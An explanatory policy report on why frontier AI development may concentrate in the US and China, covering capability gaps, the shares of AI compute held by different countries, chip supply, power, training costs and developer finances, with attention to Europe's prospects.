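# Why frontier AI development may concentrate in a few countries: chips, capital, export controls and Europe's prospects

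## What the claim says and who builds frontier models now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at a given date. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Some writers expect that soon only American companies will build them, leaving Europe (the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland) and everyone else to use models that foreigners build and can withhold. These writers differ in what they mean by the claim and in how they measure the frontier.

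### Training, running and compute

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of fragments. Developers then run further rounds of training that reward correct or helpful answers. In a training run well below frontier scale, the South Korean operator SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters on roughly 10 trillion fragments of text in about 73 days, starting with 1,024 Nvidia chips and ending with 1,536, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of state-backed AI projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington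 think tank.

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. The compute for a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public data on AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (21 followed by 24 zeros) to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Answering one request with the finished model takes far less arithmetic than training it, but every request from every user adds to the total.

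A country with few chips can still produce a strong model because even the American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. Developers also use compute to run experiments and serve users. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American policy institute RAND, compares such a country to a firm with few production lines, which can make one flagship product, but at a higher unit cost, in smaller numbers and with little room to try other designs.

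Developers also differ in what they release. An open-weight model, such as China's DeepSeek-R1, has published parameters, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and adapt it, and the developer cannot take it back. A closed model, such as GPT-5 or Claude, stays on the servers of its developer or of a licensed cloud, so customers can use it only as long as the developer, or a government with power over the developer, lets them. A country with no frontier developer can therefore keep its own copy of an open-weight model but could lose access to a closed one. However, Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

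### Three versions of the claim

The most modest version of the claim is that a few firms build frontier models, wherever those firms are based. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) starts from this version, stating that a small number of developers make the most consequential decisions while the risks are global. Epoch AI's data support it for the most capable models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score per model, every model that set a new record from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. None of the three keeps the lead for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Epoch's Jaeho Lee that found 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven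 weeks.

More companies have models one step below the frontier. By 2 August 2026, ten companies had a model that scored at least 150, which was GPT-5's score when OpenAI released it a year earlier. Six were American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Thinking Machines) and the other four were Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai).

That last fact is the core of the two-country version of the claim, which is probably the most common. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, calls the AI world "bipolar". Brookings, another American think tank, warns that Europe, Japan and other middle powers may become permanently dependent on the United States and China. Europe 2031, a five-year scenario by a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, gives Europe 5% of the world's AI compute and America 80%. It says Europe probably can no longer compete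 meaningfully in language models, and it imagines a 2031 in which a handful of people in San Francisco, Washington and Beijing decide humanity's future.

In the strongest version of the claim, only the United States remains at the frontier. It already holds first place, since Epoch finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from there. However, Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind, which is American-owned and has its headquarters in London, under both the United States and the United Kingdom, and DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro led the index in late 2025.

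The strongest version of the claim, that frontier development will concentrate in a single country, holds as a forecast only if China falls further behind. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht argues that companies following close behind the leaders need ever more compute to keep up, while their capital and access to chips are falling further behind those of the American leaders. He does not quite commit to a single country, since he counts 193 countries without a frontier developer, which leaves two if the world has 195. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) conclude that middle powers should compete on adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies.

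RAND's position falls between the two-country and America-alone versions of the claim. Its spring 2025 commentary predicted that China would likely match American models that year, and argued that the American advantage lies in total compute, which decides how many frontier companies a country can support and how widely it can deploy their models. Chinese models did not match American ones on Epoch's index in 2025. The best Chinese model of that December scored 146.5, and the best American one 155.1. The missed prediction does not undermine the argument about total compute, which does not depend on who has the best model.

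The claim also has dissenters. The European Commission's AI Office has convened an expert forum whose members discussed how to build frontier capabilities in Europe, which presupposes that this is still possible. Frederike, a critic writing on Substack, objects that *Europe 2031* buries most of its assumptions and ignores the opposite mistake of committing to a dangerous scenario that turns out not to be real.

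### Two ways to draw the frontier

"At or near the best" doesn't specify how near. One way to measure the gap is to count the months between the date the world's best model first reached a given capability and the date a follower's model matched it. This requires a common scale, and the Epoch index is the most developed one. Epoch AI builds it from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored between 0 and 1. A statistical fit across all models and benchmarks estimates how hard each benchmark is and gives each model a single number. This allows a model from 2023 to be compared with one from 2026, even though the early tests are too easy for the later model. The units are arbitrary (Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), but equal differences are meant to represent equal gains in capability.

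Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scored 157.3. The first American model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March, so the gap is a little over four months. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a gap of about seven months at the low end and about three at the high end. The true gap may be longer than measured, because developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

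Whether China counts as a frontier developer depends on the cut-off chosen for how far behind a country's models can be. Epoch puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to fourteen (its data end in December 2025), so China would usually qualify under a one-year cut-off but never under a three-month one.

A frontier model can also be defined by a fixed amount of training compute. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines one as a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can check this threshold against its own records before anyone has tested the model, which is a good reason for lawmakers to use it. Schwab and colleagues use the same threshold to decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer. None of the twenty they cover, which include the European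 Union, had one on 30 July 2026. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute is below the threshold.

On Epoch's estimates to the end of 2025, the leading Chinese developers fall below it too:

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^26? | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | xAI, United States | 5.0 × 10^26 | Yes | 146.9 |
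| Grok 3 | xAI, United States | 3.5 × 10^26 | Yes | 139.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, United States | 6.6 × 10^25 | No | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | 143.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 4.0 × 10^24 | No | 139.7 |

So whether China counts depends on the definition. With a generous cut-off in months, China is a frontier country and the two-country version of the claim holds. With the fixed line, the United States is the only frontier country, at least through 2025. Schwab and colleagues mix the two definitions. They treat the United States and China as the places where developers build frontier models, but exclude France and Canada by a test that China would also fail on Epoch's figures.

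However, the fixed compute line excludes GPT-5, which was the best model in the world when OpenAI released it, and includes Grok 3, which scored about the same as DeepSeek-R1 after nearly ninety times as much training compute. The compute estimates are also shaky. Epoch marks those for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max as speculative and has none for most Claude and Gemini models. Its figures also predate Kimi K3, so a Chinese developer may have crossed the line since. Distance in months is a better measure of which countries can build models as good as the best, because it tracks what a model can do rather than how much compute its developer used.

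### The standing by country in late 2026

In August 2026 the best model from each place on the Epoch index was as follows, with Google DeepMind on the American side.

| | Best model | Release | Score | First American model to match it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 162.5 | |
| China | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 |
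| Europe | Mistral Medium 3.5 (Mistral) | April 2026 | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 |

Mistral released a stronger model, Large 4, in October. *Tech race*, published in November by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, lists Large 4 as the only European model among the world's 64 best. The other 63 are American or Chinese. ECFR places Large 4 roughly a year behind its American competitors. The count is good evidence that Europe has one serious developer, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is, because a company that releases many variants fills many places. OpenAI, for example, put three versions of GPT-5.6 on the Epoch index in a single day. The count also can't distinguish the two-country version of the claim from the America-alone version, because it combines American and Chinese models.

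CNAS similarly finds that companies in the United States and China developed virtually all of the top-ranked models on LMArena as of 30 July 2026. LMArena ranks models by the votes of users who compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which. China looks much closer to the United States on LMArena than on Epoch's index. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that in May 2023 the best American model had more than 1,300 Arena points and the best Chinese one fewer than 1,000, and that the gap had nearly closed by March 2026. The two measures most likely differ because voters struggle to tell apart two good answers to an ordinary question, while Epoch's index gives more weight to hard tasks on which models still perform differently.

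Stanford also counts "notable" models. Caixin Global (2026), citing the same report, lists 50 American and 30 Chinese ones. For 2024, CFR lists 40 American, 15 Chinese and three European. If the criteria stayed the same, China's output doubled while America's grew by a quarter. However, a model can be notable without being near the frontier.

American companies still lead after the newest releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares it with a rival from another American company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The margins between them are OpenAI's own figures. On the main comparison, a test of professional work, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Claude's only 113.

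### What could narrow the field or widen it

A snapshot cannot settle the forecast, which depends on several mechanisms. Some of them favour the countries already in front:

- Chips. Most of the world's AI compute goes to the United States; Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the share at 72% since 2022.
- Cost. Each generation of models may need more money than all but a few companies can raise.
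- Export controls. Washington restricts which chips, and which machines for making chips, other countries can buy.
- Feedback. Leicht argues that capable models help to build better ones, that revenue buys more compute, and that users generate data which attracts more users.
- Control of access. A government that can decide who uses a closed model can also decide which foreign firms and agencies fall behind.

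Other factors help followers. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, or start from open weights. Governments can also fund projects that private investors won't. CNAS tracks 185 government-backed projects for AI infrastructure, models or data, but more than three-fifths of them disclose a foreign partner, usually an American one.

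## Where the world's AI chips are

Epoch AI puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72%, counting chips by the country where they ended up. Epoch also counts chips by owner, which makes China's share about half as large. Both counts can be right, because a country can "have" compute in several senses.

An AI chip does a huge number of multiplications at once, and these make up most of the arithmetic in training and running a model. Chips vary widely in capacity, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. Those chips need over 10 gigawatts (GW) of power, about twice what New York City consumes.

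### Four senses of "a country's compute"

Officials in several countries could count the same AI chips as theirs. If a French company trains a model on Nvidia chips in a Microsoft data centre in Sweden, Swedish officials could count the chips because they are in Sweden, American officials because American companies designed and own them, French officials because a French company rents them, and Taiwanese officials because a Taiwanese company made them.

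Chips run on the power grid and fall under the laws of the country where they are located, but their owner chooses the customers and may answer to another government. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold around 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to ECFR's *Tomorrow's market today* (2026). The CLOUD Act, an American law, requires such companies to produce data they control even when they store it abroad (Capri, *The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure*, 2026).

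The company that uses a chip may not own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, many of them hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large cloud data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Developers sometimes rent from competitors. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. Companies can also rent chips in other countries. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in data centres outside China, with some restrictions, according to Epoch AI's study of smuggling.

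American companies lead in designing AI chips. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, credits Nvidia alone with about half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of the computing capacity. Asian companies do most of the manufacturing. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, SK Hynix and Samsung make memory in South Korea, and Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble servers. Europe has no AI chip designer of global significance, although it supplies the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon.

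The parts of the AI supply chain linked to a country's firms can be quite different from the parts located on its territory. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain but find only one position in Switzerland. They link Vietnamese companies to one position but find four in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. They add that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control.

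Governments bargain over where AI chips are located and who operates them. When the United States considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, the deliberations focused on these questions and on what obligations would come with access, according to a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis.

### Three estimates and why they differ

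| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, from customs records | Compute delivered to each country, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | Not given |
| Epoch AI, by owner | Compute that companies owned at the end of 2025 | 71%, five hyperscalers only | Just over 5% | Not given |
| Bruegel, as ECFR reports it | "AI computing capacity" in 2026 | About 78% | Not given | About 5% |

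The customs estimate relies on factories in Taiwan, which package nearly all advanced AI chips by mounting the processor and its memory together as one unit. Researchers can follow the chips from there through trade records, as the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) describes. Epoch then adds an estimate of the chips that China makes for itself. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its share of compute is much lower because many of its chips are weaker models.

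The 72% is an average over four and a half years, and the American share has been rising. It was 60% to 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data.

Customs records don't show who owns or uses a chip after it arrives, and they are accurate only if the declarations are. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An estimate based only on the Malaysian records would have placed most of those servers in the wrong country.

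Epoch AI bases its ownership estimate on sales instead of shipments. For Nvidia, it uses quarterly AI chip revenue and the price of each chip type to work out how many the company sold. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October 2025. Epoch then divides the world total among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own studies of large data centres.

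Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself, though the estimate ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million.

The five hyperscalers' 71% share by ownership and the United States' 72% share by location are close only by coincidence. The hyperscalers also own chips in other countries, and some chips in the United States belong to other companies, such as CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. If Epoch counted every American owner, the American share by ownership would be higher than 71%.

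China's two figures are further apart, probably mostly because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. If Google's 5 million H100e are a quarter of the world total, that total is about 20 million, and China's 5% is a little over 1 million. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median raises China's share to 8–9%, and adding the top of the range raises it to about 13%. The two counts also end six months apart, and the count by location would include any foreign-owned chips in China.

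Bruegel's estimate is harder to judge because ECFR gives the two percentages without a method, so they could refer to location or to ownership. They are consistent with other figures. For example, *Special Compute Zones*, from the European think tank CFG, cites Epoch for 5% in the European Union and nearly 75% in the United States. But this agreement is weak confirmation, because Bruegel also uses Epoch's data, at least in *Stack battles*, and the estimates may share errors. A figure for the European Union also leaves out Norway and the United Kingdom, while the similar share in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* is for Europe as a whole. That share is down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025, and most of that compute is now in the Nordic countries.

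None of these estimates counts rented compute by the renter's nationality, but two of the three companies that have led Epoch's capability index rent their chips. A European developer can therefore use chips beyond Europe's 5% share if it can pay and the owner will rent to it.

### Shares in other units

China's share of the world's AI compute roughly doubles when measured in power instead of computing speed, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Europe 2031, using Epoch's ownership data, puts the share at about 5% in H100e and 11.5% in GW. Planners need the GW figure to connect data centres to a grid, but H100e is the better unit for judging who can train a frontier model, because it measures how much arithmetic the chips can do.

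H100e measures only the arithmetic a chip can do in theory, but chips that serve users often wait on memory or on data from other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a newer index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on that index, while capacity measured by arithmetic alone grew 2.6 times. Epoch also warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not match their performance in use.

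The American lead looks much smaller when measured by the capacity of all data centres. The Austrian Federal Economic Chamber's *Brussels Economic Monitor* (WKO, 2026) uses International Energy Agency data to put installed capacity at 53.7 GW in the United States, 31.9 GW in China and 11.9 GW in the European Union. These figures must include ordinary data centres, which host websites and company software, because the American figure alone exceeds the roughly 30 GW that Europe 2031 gives for all AI data centres worldwide at the start of 2026.

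Counting sites also makes the American lead over China look smaller. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an Oxford University count of AI computing hubs in which American companies run 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. That is an American lead over China of about two to one, compared with seven to one in Epoch's customs data. The count gives small and giant hubs equal weight. Lists of individual clusters also tend to miss Chinese ones. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their Chinese data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and China discloses little.

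### How fast the total grows

A country has to add chips quickly just to keep its share of the world's AI computing capacity. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, 100 units of capacity today would become 1,089 in two years. A country with five units today would then need about 54 to keep its 5% share, nearly 11 times as many as it has now. To reach 20%, it would need 218, about 44 times as many.

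The growth a region needs to reach a target share of the world's compute is the target share divided by its present share, multiplied by the world's growth over the period. Because growth compounds each year, the result depends heavily on the annual rate, which has fallen. According to Epoch AI, the compute that chipmakers sell each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Europe 2031 puts current growth, measured in GW, at about 2.2-fold a year.

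| World growth per year | To stay at 5% for two years | To go from 5% to 20% in two years | Share of all new compute needed to reach 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3× (average since 2022) | 11× | 44× | 22% |
| 2.6× (latest year) | 7× | 27× | 23% |
| 2.2× (Europe 2031, in GW) | 5× | 19× | 24% |

Slower growth reduces the number of chips the country must buy but doesn't make the target much easier, because fewer new chips are available. In every row, the country needs more than a fifth of the compute the world adds over the two years. In the first half of 2026, 78% of new compute went to the United States and 22% went to all other countries, including China. So a country at 5% would need roughly all the new compute that now goes to countries other than the United States.

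Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) describes a plan to raise Europe's share from 5% to 15% by 2030. Its backers include the economist Philippe Aghion and the former European commissioner Margrethe Vestager. The plan calls for €100 billion in commitments from Europe and is meant to attract €1.5 trillion from private investors.

Europe 2031 works out a similar goal for 2031, when it expects world capacity to reach around 370 GW and growth to have slowed to about 1.25 times a year. Fifteen per cent of that capacity is about 55 GW. Europe had roughly 1.5 GW at the start of 2026, if its share of world capacity was 5%. The data centres that companies and governments have already announced would bring Europe to almost 21 GW, if developers build most of them. That would be more than a tenfold increase, but it would leave Europe's share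 about where it is now.

### What decides where chips go

The supply of AI chips is nearly fixed in the short run, so when one country gets more, the others mostly get fewer. Each chip needs a processor from one of the most advanced factories, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of very fast memory beside the processor) and advanced packaging to join them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes this supply chain as increasingly strained. According to CEPA, TSMC is spending near the top of its planned range of $52–56 billion on new capacity and still warns that capacity is tight. Europe 2031 assumes that chipmakers are already producing near their maximum. In its forecast, if Europe reached a 15% share, about nine percentage points would come from the United States and one and a half from China.

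When supply is this tight, buyers who order early and in bulk have an advantage. Capri reports that in July 2026 Nvidia placed large orders with TSMC for chips and packaging and signed billion-dollar deals with SK Hynix and Samsung. Google gets much of its compute from chips it designs itself. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. These were equivalent to 2 million H100s, almost twice the total Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

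Smaller companies struggle to finance orders on this scale. The large American cloud companies pay for most of their building out of their own earnings, but a smaller European company needs a bank loan, and the bank needs an estimate of what the data centre will earn over the life of the loan. ECFR argues that banks can't make this estimate because companies rent out compute in private deals and no public price exists. It proposes a European exchange where companies can agree today on the price of compute in several months' time. Chips lose value quickly as new generations appear, so ECFR suggests short contracts and a separate price index for each generation.

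Existing sites attract more chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 200,000 the following February at the same site. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, according to Epoch AI. A new site needs land, permits and a grid connection, which take several years even on optimistic assumptions, so Europe 2031 expects most of the extra capacity from a European decision in 2026 to arrive only in 2030 or 2031. It suggests building on old industrial sites in Germany and Poland, some of which still have grid connections of a gigawatt or more. The companies with the most sites are American, and North America accounts for more than half of the world's data centre construction, according to CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels.

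### Whether power will push chips out of the United States

Data centres can afford expensive electricity. Power averaged about $95 per megawatt-hour on Europe's wholesale markets in 2025, and ECFR calculates that a server full of the newest chips would bring in around $8,540 for each megawatt-hour it used, at Amazon's list rental prices. Most of that isn't profit, because the chips are expensive, but a developer would still lose much more by waiting a year for a grid connection than by paying double for power. Connection speed therefore probably matters more than electricity prices when developers choose a site.

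Queues for a grid connection in the United States run to years, and permits add further delay, according to CEPA, which argues that electricity increasingly limits how much compute America can use. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 GW short of power by 2028, nearly as much as all the data centre capacity now installed in the country. Because this forecast is reported second-hand on a markets blog, it is better evidence that investors expect a serious shortage than of how large the shortage will be. Heffernan also writes that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. China has power to spare but too few good chips.

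So far the American power shortage has not diverted chips to other countries. The American share of new compute rose from about 60% to 78% while developers were complaining about the grid. This may be a weaker guide to 2028, because chips that arrived in early 2026 went into buildings whose developers had secured power some time before. A shortage of new grid connections would affect the customs data only later.

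Announced projects are the best sign of a coming shift. Europe 2031 lists sites of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates (5 GW), India (5 GW), South Korea (4 GW), Canada (3.6 GW), Saudi Arabia (3.5 GW) and Brazil (2.5 GW). They total almost 24 GW, more than its forecast for all of Europe in 2031. Developers may never finish some of them, and Europe 2031 says this risk is greater in these countries than in the United States or Europe. It expects the American share, measured in GW, to be a little under 70% in 2031. Power may be one reason for these projects, but governments also want data centres for their own purposes.

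Europe might not benefit if American companies went abroad for power. ECFR thinks Europe has the electricity but lacks the finance. Europe 2031 leaves open whether European sites would get power faster or slower than other Western ones, but says some companies might accept a longer wait for political reasons. If an American company builds in the Gulf or Norway because it can't get a grid connection at home, America's share of the world's chips falls in Epoch's count by location but not in its count by owner.

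## What a frontier model costs and who can pay for it

Developers can rent chips, even abroad, so who can train a frontier model depends heavily on money. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. No other frontier company has disclosed as much about what its models cost. OpenAI is still privately held, and Alphabet does not publish separate accounts for Google DeepMind.

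### The parts of the cost

The final training run is the long computation that sets a model's parameters. The developer also pays for small runs that test ideas, runs that fail, and later rounds of evaluation and further training. It pays researchers and engineers, and it pays for data, including licences for text and wages for people who write and grade example answers. These costs are fixed, meaning they stay the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million, while the cost of the data centres that answer users' requests grows with use.

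Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, made the most detailed early estimates of the fixed part. They put GPT-4's final training run at $40 million in hardware and energy, but they also estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The figures differ by a factor of twenty because the chips were still there when the run ended. So Cottier and colleagues charge the run only with the value that the chips lost during it:

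cost of the run ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Chips lose value at a yearly rate of about 0.32, estimated from how quickly newer chips improve. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips worth $30,000 each. The chips cost $600 million, and the run uses up about $47 million of their value. A company that will keep the chips busy afterwards can count only the $47 million as the run's chip cost, but a newcomer that wants its own hardware needs the full $600 million before it can start.

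The newcomer could rent chips instead. Cottier and colleagues also multiplied chip-hours by public cloud prices, which gave costs about twice as high on average. They regard these as overestimates for frontier developers, which own their chips or have private deals with a cloud company. A newcomer with no such deal would pay something like the public price, so the same training run may cost it twice as much.

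For four models (OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra), the team estimated the full development cost. They multiplied the compute of the final training run by a factor of 1.2 to 4 to cover experiments, and estimated staff costs from the contributors listed for each model. Staff, including pay in company shares, made up 29–49% of the total, computing hardware 47–64%, and energy only 2–6%. The staff figure is the least certain because the team had to guess how much of their time contributors had spent on the model, and for most models they used a range of 5% to 80%. The estimates leave out the cost of data, so the totals are somewhat too low.

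The growth rate is more useful than any single dollar figure because both ways of pricing compute gave nearly the same rate. Across 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release, the cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that trend continues from GPT-4, a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The ends of the interval give about $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion, so the forecast is uncertain even if the trend holds, and the data stop at the end of 2023.

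### Spending since then

Anthropic's accounts contain newer and much larger numbers, though for a broader category than one training run. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* splits the compute bill like this:

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
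| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

The last two rows are Tom's Hardware's estimates, because Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its compute. The bottom row also includes Claude use by Anthropic's own staff. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the $5.93 billion was spent on any single final training run.

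At that pace, a year of training, research and internal use costs about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimated that training and research cost $4.1 billion in 2025, based on reports in The Information, a technology news site. It calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. If the two figures are comparable, the cost has roughly tripled in a year, faster than the trend Cottier and colleagues found for single training runs. Expenses other than compute, including salaries, made up about 30% of Anthropic's total in 2025.

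### Why fixed costs favour a few firms

A developer pays for a model before the model has earned anything, and then has little time to earn the money back, because leading models typically hold first place for only about seven weeks. A model goes on selling after a rival passes it, but customers drift to newer ones and the developer itself soon brings out a replacement. How much revenue the developer needs follows from three numbers:

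revenue needed per year = cost of a generation ÷ (margin × life in years)

The margin is the share of each dollar of revenue that remains after the developer has paid for serving users and for selling the product. If a generation costs $5 billion, the margin is 50% and the model sells for one year, the developer needs $10 billion in revenue. That is about 42 million people paying $20 a month. The result moves a lot with each input:

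| Cost of a generation | Margin | Life | Revenue needed per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 billion | 50% | 1 year | $10 billion |
| $5 billion | 50% | 6 months | $20 billion |
| $5 billion | 20% | 1 year | $25 billion |
| $5 billion | 80% | 1 year | $6.3 billion |
| $1 billion | 50% | 1 year | $2 billion |

Rivals make it harder for a developer to recover the cost of a model. They shorten the model's commercial life by releasing better ones and reduce its margin by pushing down its price. A field with many equally good developers therefore tends to shrink, because each needs more revenue while getting a smaller share of the market.

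Anthropic's accounts show how much the margin matters. In the first half of 2026 it kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, up from two cents a year earlier. At 66%, research compute of $12 billion a year requires about $18 billion in revenue, and Anthropic was earning at nearly twice that rate. It still made an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, because staff, pay in shares and other costs took roughly another $5.5 billion. At the previous year's margin, no plausible revenue would have covered even that year's smaller research bill. Tom's Hardware cautions that demand exceeded Anthropic's supply of compute throughout the period, which probably raised the margin. Anthropic warns that margins may fall as new hardware arrives before the revenue it will support.

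Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI set them beside its estimate for Anthropic:

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
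| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Research compute per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $2.70 | $6.80 |

Z.ai spent twenty times as much on compute to develop models as on compute to run them for users. Its research budget was tiny by American standards but still far more than its revenue could cover. MiniMax's expenses were about six times its revenue and Z.ai's nearly twelve times. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* puts expenses at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai at two to three times revenue, but on these figures that is true only of Anthropic.

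Fixed costs alone don't explain why so few developers compete at the frontier. Analysts at Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimated that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. If each developer needed only $10 billion a year, that revenue could support seventeen of them. There are far fewer at the frontier, mostly because customers concentrate on the best models and because the leaders put their revenue into the next generation, which raises the cost of keeping up. The cost of a frontier model therefore depends on what the richest competitors spend, and it rises with their sales.

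### Who has the money

The companies that build data centres spend the most. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta will spend more than $700 billion in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure, according to forecasts cited by ECFR. The European Commission's InvestAI plan aims to raise €200 billion from public and private sources over several years.

Spending by cloud companies lets a developer operate at the frontier without building much itself. Anthropic's own capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 because cloud companies had bought the chips it used (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Chips and related equipment account for around 80% of a data centre's cost. Anthropic has begun to buy some of that equipment for centres that others operate, so its capital needs will rise.

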